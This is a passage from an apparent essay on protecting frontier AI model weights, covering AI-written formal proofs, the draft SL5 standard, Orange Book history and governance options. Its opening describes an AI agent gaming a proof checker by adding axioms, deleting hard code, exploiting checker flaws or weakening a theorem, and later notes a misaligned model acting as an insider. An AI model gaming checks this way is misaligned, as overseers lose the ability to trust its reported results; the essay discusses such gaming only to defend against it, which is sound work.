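Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. That is a good answer to accidental mistakes, but an AI agent told to make the checker accept a file has easier options than proving the theorem. It could add an axiom, delete the difficult part of the program, or exploit a flaw in the checker like the one in Lean in July.

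The AI agent could also weaken the theorem. Suppose a lab wants to prove that its key store never releases a key without two signatures. The agent might add the condition "if the key store has received no requests". The theorem would then be true and the checker would accept its proof, but it would be useless because it wouldn't cover a key store that has received requests.

The simplest guard is to keep the program and the main theorem in files that the agent can't edit. A separate system that the agent also can't change should run the checker and list the axioms. Using more than one checker also helps, and six have accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone still has to read the definitions, because one that looks harmless can hide an assumption. For example, if the definition of "release" left out backups, a key could leave the store in a backup without violating the theorem.

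The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a published proof in this way. The proof was about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers had already listed their assumptions when they announced the proof. Some were common, such as a sound Lean kernel, and others were less so, including that the connections between separately verified parts worked. The Foundation catalogued the assumptions and results in the proof files, starting with the axioms. A lab would need a similar review of every important component, done by someone who did not write the proof.

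That is worth doing even when the developers are honest. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about AI-written proofs but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

### When the code changes

A proof about one version of a program may not hold for the next. In SymCrypt, engineers can regenerate the Lean model and rerun the proofs whenever the Rust code changes. If a proof fails, either the proof needs updating or the change introduced a bug. AI agents can repair many of these proofs, which may be as valuable as writing the original proofs, because few companies could employ enough specialists to keep up with their programmers.

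Proofs about compiled code break more easily. A new compiler version may put a variable in a different register, which could break parts of a 600,000-line proof even if the source hasn't changed. AI can try to repair the proof, but the lab has to pay for that work and wait for it before each release. The tools change too, and Klaus and colleagues had trouble because their tools relied on different versions of Lean.

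Waiting for an updated proof is a bigger problem when a security fix is urgent, because the lab has to either keep running code with a known bug or deploy the fix without a current proof. Labs seldom face that choice with small, stable components.

### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

Attackers can use AI too. Anthropic writes in its report on the October project that most software is full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit. RAND wrote in 2024 that a leading state may have dozens of zero-days, enough to defeat one layer of defence after another. Mainly leading states had such a stock before, but a weaker attacker with a capable model might now build a similar one without a state's budget.

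Defenders also use AI to look for bugs, but repairs are much slower than discovery. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May, the projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Repairs were slow mainly because there weren't enough people to check the reports and fix the code, not because of false alarms. Outside reviewers confirmed about 91% of the 1,900 findings they examined. Anthropic reports that reviewers also agreed with the model's severity rating for 62% of a group of 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical.

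### Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI-written proofs could end defenders' race to patch the next vulnerability. As a rough illustration, suppose a gateway has 100 exploitable bugs. The lab's AI model finds 95, and engineers fix them. Six months later, a state gets a better model with a 50% chance of finding each of the other five. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If the lab had instead proved that the gateway has no bugs of this kind, a better model would help the state only if it could find a false assumption or a flaw in the proof tools.

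Defenders also choose the program they verify. If one feature makes a proof too difficult, the lab can remove that feature before anyone attacks the system. When an AI fails to prove something, the lab loses only time and compute, and may find a bug.

An attacker, however, can ignore the verified part. Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and its proofs without human help, according to kirancodes, but a single agent then found the bugs described earlier, which were in the library's runtime and unverified code. An AI that can write proofs can also test each of their assumptions for weaknesses and attack everything the lab has not verified, which includes most of the software that handles the weights.

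Proofs also help only the people who use the verified version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only when there are concrete plans for getting people to adopt the result. It also recommends other defences that can protect larger programs sooner.

Whether AI helps a lab more than its attackers depends mostly on how much code an attacker can reach. If the only way in is through a gateway of a few thousand lines, AI probably helps the lab more, because the lab could now hope to verify that code in months and keep the proof up to date. If an intruder can also reach Linux, the GPU drivers and the scheduler, AI helps the intruder more for now, because it can already find bugs in such software far faster than anyone can prove it correct. A lab can start to improve its position without waiting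 for better provers, by removing features and closing connections. Each removal immediately gives an attacker less to work with and leaves less code to verify later.

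## Could a working AI lab live with a high-assurance system?

Cheaper proofs remove only one of the obstacles that stopped earlier high-assurance systems. In 1990 Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, cancelled a hypervisor that had just done well in field tests. The company had spent most of a decade building it to meet the highest US security rating.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

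The rating came from the Orange Book, a set of criteria that the US Defense Department published in 1983. Its classes ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. An A1 system needed a formal argument that its design followed a security model, such as one in which no program could move Top Secret data to a file readable with only a Secret clearance. Lipner (2015) explains in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that an early draft also had a class A2, which required proof down to the source code. The final version dropped A2, so even the highest class required less than seL4's developers later proved.

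Digital's VAX security kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer, each at its own classification level. It had almost 50,000 executable statements, several times the size of seL4. The project began in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full field tests started only in late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer ones. The engineers had left out Ethernet to save time, and potential customers complained. The kernel let many users share one large computer, but much of the market had moved to individual workstations. US export rules would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies.

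Lipner, who managed the group responsible, decided to cancel the product for commercial reasons that had little to do with the kernel's security. He did not expect sales to repay the cost of bringing the product up to date, although some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers.

Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the next class down. Honeywell stopped its formal work and aimed for the lower class. Lipner counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products, and four of them were at A1.

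The security model also made ordinary work difficult. In an experiment with military email, sending a Secret reply to a Top Secret message broke the rule against moving information to a lower classification, even if the reply contained nothing sensitive. Lipner describes the system as almost unusable. Designers could let certain trusted programs break the rule, but each exception weakened the argument that the system was secure. An AI researcher who wants to take a single graph out of an isolated cluster would have the same problem.

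### The products that survived

SCOMP's descendant, an operating system called STOP, was the only high-assurance product from that period still on sale when Lipner looked in 2014. The defence company BAE Systems now owns STOP and lists it among the secure operating systems on which it builds cross-domain gateways. In *Cross Domain Solutions*, the company claims "hundreds of deployments" for one gateway, the XTS Guard 7.

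A gateway avoids most of the problems Digital had. Nobody writes programs on it or uses it for email, so it needs few features, and it can stay in service for years while the computers on either side change. A military agency that has to connect two networks also can't buy a cheaper product that lacks the security. However, STOP comes from the product line whose maker gave up formal work, so its survival is better evidence of demand for guarded gateways than for proofs.

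### What AI labs say about their own security

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 developers and lists protection of model weights as a common element. The developers commit to much less than SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections aimed at criminal groups and most insiders, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state operations that specifically target the company. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

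Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report and wrote IFP's proposal, criticised the 2025 policies of two other labs. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, though it has since replaced the version of the policy he read. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

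Outside estimates are no higher. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that even the best current practice falls short of SL5.

Labs have nevertheless accepted some inconvenient measures. In 2025, Anthropic introduced early limits on how fast data could leave its systems, among other protections. These limits were a weaker form of the one in the draft SL5 standard. Anthropic found that they forced it to learn where its data was going. A lab would have to learn this anyway before it could enclose a cluster behind verified gateways.

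### Where research and isolation collide

The table compares common lab practice with the draft SL5 standard and RAND's design for a sealed site that only runs finished models.

| Common practice | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's inference site |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers change code and rerun it many times a day | Only tested, signed code where the weights are; more freedom elsewhere on the network | Fixed software |
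| Staff connect from offices and homes | Access only from secured rooms, which may be in several cities | Restricted physical access |
| One training run can use several buildings | Large transfers between sites go on encrypted drives | No training |
| Data and software packages arrive from the internet | Everything waits in a separate area for screening | Only requests and approved updates |
| Suppliers' engineers repair machines | A vetted employee escorts them and logs what they do | Restricted physical access |

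The secured rooms would be a big change for people used to ordinary offices. Thiergart and colleagues call for rooms with no windows, no wireless devices and interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Only employees with the highest of five internal clearances could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

The ban on interactive programming near the weights would slow some research much more than the rest. Researchers who test prompts can send requests from the wider network, but those who study a model's internal workings have to run new code directly on the weights. Suppose such an experiment takes half an hour, so a researcher can do 16 in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing each new program adds three and a half hours, the researcher can do only two. Much safety research involves studying models' internal workings, so protecting the weights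 this way could make it harder to find out whether a model is dangerous.

A lab could reduce the delay by approving flexible tools in advance. For example, one signed program might let researchers choose any layer of the model and measure its activity on any text. They could then change the settings instead of the code. But each new option gives an intruder another feature to misuse, and a tool that can do everything researchers want is close to a programming language.

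Outside data creates a different conflict. Under the draft, automated systems screen all incoming data for attacks, and people review what those systems flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect adversarial content from a sophisticated attacker, so the screening would delay the lab's data and still let some poisoned documents through.

### A fixed inference site or a training cluster?

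Inference suits high-assurance software much better than training does, because operators can leave inference software unchanged for months. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could test the technology, serve government customers, and provide emergency hosting for models that turn out after training to need much stronger protection.

By then, a state may already have copied the last training checkpoint, in which case it would not need to attack the sealed site. The site also could not undo earlier sabotage. An inference site is still a sensible first project, but it protects the lab's most valuable model only if the training cluster was secure too.

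Isolation restricts the design of a training cluster as well as its software. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the chips normally combine their gradients 8,640 times a day. Two sites that could exchange gradients only on encrypted drives might do so once a day. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of a form of reinforcement learning that synchronises daily in this way, but they concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules and list the question as open. A lab that needs more power than one location can supply would have to solve this problem or train at a smaller scale.

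### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its technical group has grown to about 100 people. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, from the research training programme MATS, describes plans for a new version of the standard and for voluntary industry standards developed with NIST and the labs.

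A central part of the plan is that a lab can wait to impose the restrictions until a model justifies them. It would prepare buildings, chips and vetted staff early, but work normally until then. Switching in six months is realistic only if the slow work is already finished. Thiergart and colleagues warn, for example, that a lab cannot influence a chip's design once it is complete. The lab would also need practice, because if no team had done real research on the isolated network, staff would probably spend the first months after the switch finding out which daily tasks no longer worked.

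Even if the SL5 standard is met on schedule, that could be too late for its main users, the labs that automate their research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars. He wants the US government, after a feasibility study and the inference pilots, to own the facilities and run them with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. He also wants DARPA to start a formal verification programme specifically for frontier AI, with tools that organisations without specialists could use. He argues that developing these options does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of the preparation, but he gives no estimate of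 how much research a lab would lose once it put the restrictions into effect. That loss could easily matter more to a lab than the cost of construction.

### Would a lab choose this?

Nevo doubts that labs will do enough by themselves, because much of the harm from a theft or a planted backdoor would fall on other people, and because a lab that slows down to secure its models could lose ground to competitors that do not.

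To take invented figures, suppose isolation costs a lab $3 billion a year, including lost research, and cuts the yearly chance of a serious theft from 20% to 5%. If a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, isolation saves it an average of $1.5 billion a year, so it is a bad investment for the lab. But if the same theft would cost society as a whole $50 billion, isolation saves an average of $7.5 billion a year, well over what it costs. A lab's managers could therefore estimate the risk correctly and still make the wrong decision for society.

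RAND's 2026 design is the strongest argument that a sealed facility is technically feasible, since it relies on proven technology. A year earlier, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. But RAND's design gives up general use, and a lab that refused it would do so for that reason. Engineers could therefore build the facility and labs could still decline to move their research into it.

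Labs may object less as AI takes over more of the research. AI agents can run thousands of experiments inside an isolated network without staff needing access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let such agents run unreviewed code in confined environments away from the weights. But the draft counts a misaligned model as a possible insider, so a lab that uses many AI researchers would have many possible insiders. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, which suggests serious interest but not a commitment to adopt it.

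### Are proofs a good use of AI labour?

Some of that AI labour could go into formal verification. A small program can check a proof, so a lab doesn't have to trust the AI model that wrote it, as long as people have reviewed the theorem. Few other kinds of research done by AI are as easy to check.

The main drawback of having AI agents write proofs is that they could instead be looking for misconfigured access or replacing unsafe code, which often brings quicker benefits. Proofs seem most worthwhile for the few components that everything else depends on.

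Andrew Dickson is sceptical of a more ambitious idea, that people could prove AI systems safe in the physical world. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that proofs are about symbols. A strong guarantee about the world would require an adequate model of it and accurate measurements of its starting state, and nobody has either for complex dangers. People would also have to keep inspecting any physical device the proof described for wear and tampering.

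Attacks on memory chips and processors support Dickson's point, though proofs about code were not his main target. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that chips should run only programs that come with proofs of safety. Supporters of such ideas reply that engineers don't need a complete model of the world, because they can design for a wide safety margin and choose devices that are simple to analyse. A data diode is a good example, because an inspector can open the box and see that the receiving end has no light source. Dickson is still right that somebody has to inspect the device, and do so again after every repair. A lab's accelerators can't be inspected so simply.

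### Who could require it?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regimes with weak leadership, requirements, checks or penalties had more security gaps. It then compared four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Whom it covers | Security | Compliance | Burden on labs |
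|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law with government enforcement | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the US government | Labs that want those sales | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Labs that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Labs that take part | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first approach could realistically force every leading lab to prepare for attacks by the most capable states. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend it outright, because the right choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

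The Orange Book was an early attempt to improve security through government purchasing, and its results support RAND's middling rating for that approach. A 1987 policy required US agencies that handled national security information to use systems in the fairly low class C2 by 1992. Lipner writes that this worked because vendors had their standard products evaluated and agencies could hardly buy anything else. But agencies did not buy enough systems in the higher classes, and they often waived their own requirements when a cheaper or newer product was available. A government that wanted SL5 would have to commit to paying for it, as it would under Nevo's plan for publicly owned facilities.

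Private customers have less reason to insist. A stolen model harms the lab and perhaps the public, but the customer's service continues as before. Customers would suffer from a sabotaged model, so they might demand evidence about how a lab protects its training. Insurers could offer lower premiums to labs with better security, but only to reduce losses they would have to pay for. Cyber policies rarely cover the value of stolen trade secrets, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks. An insurer might therefore push a lab towards SL3, but it has little reason to offer a further discount for SL5.

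Any of these bodies would also have to decide what to check. Orange Book evaluators demanded so much design documentation that vendors hired contractors to write it, while the programmers worked without it. By the late 1990s, according to Lipner, evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Testing by attackers is harder to satisfy with paperwork. RAND's government-enforced model includes independent penetration tests, and Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers use undisclosed bugs, break-ins and insider passwords. For verified components, a regulator could first give the attackers the assumptions behind each proof.
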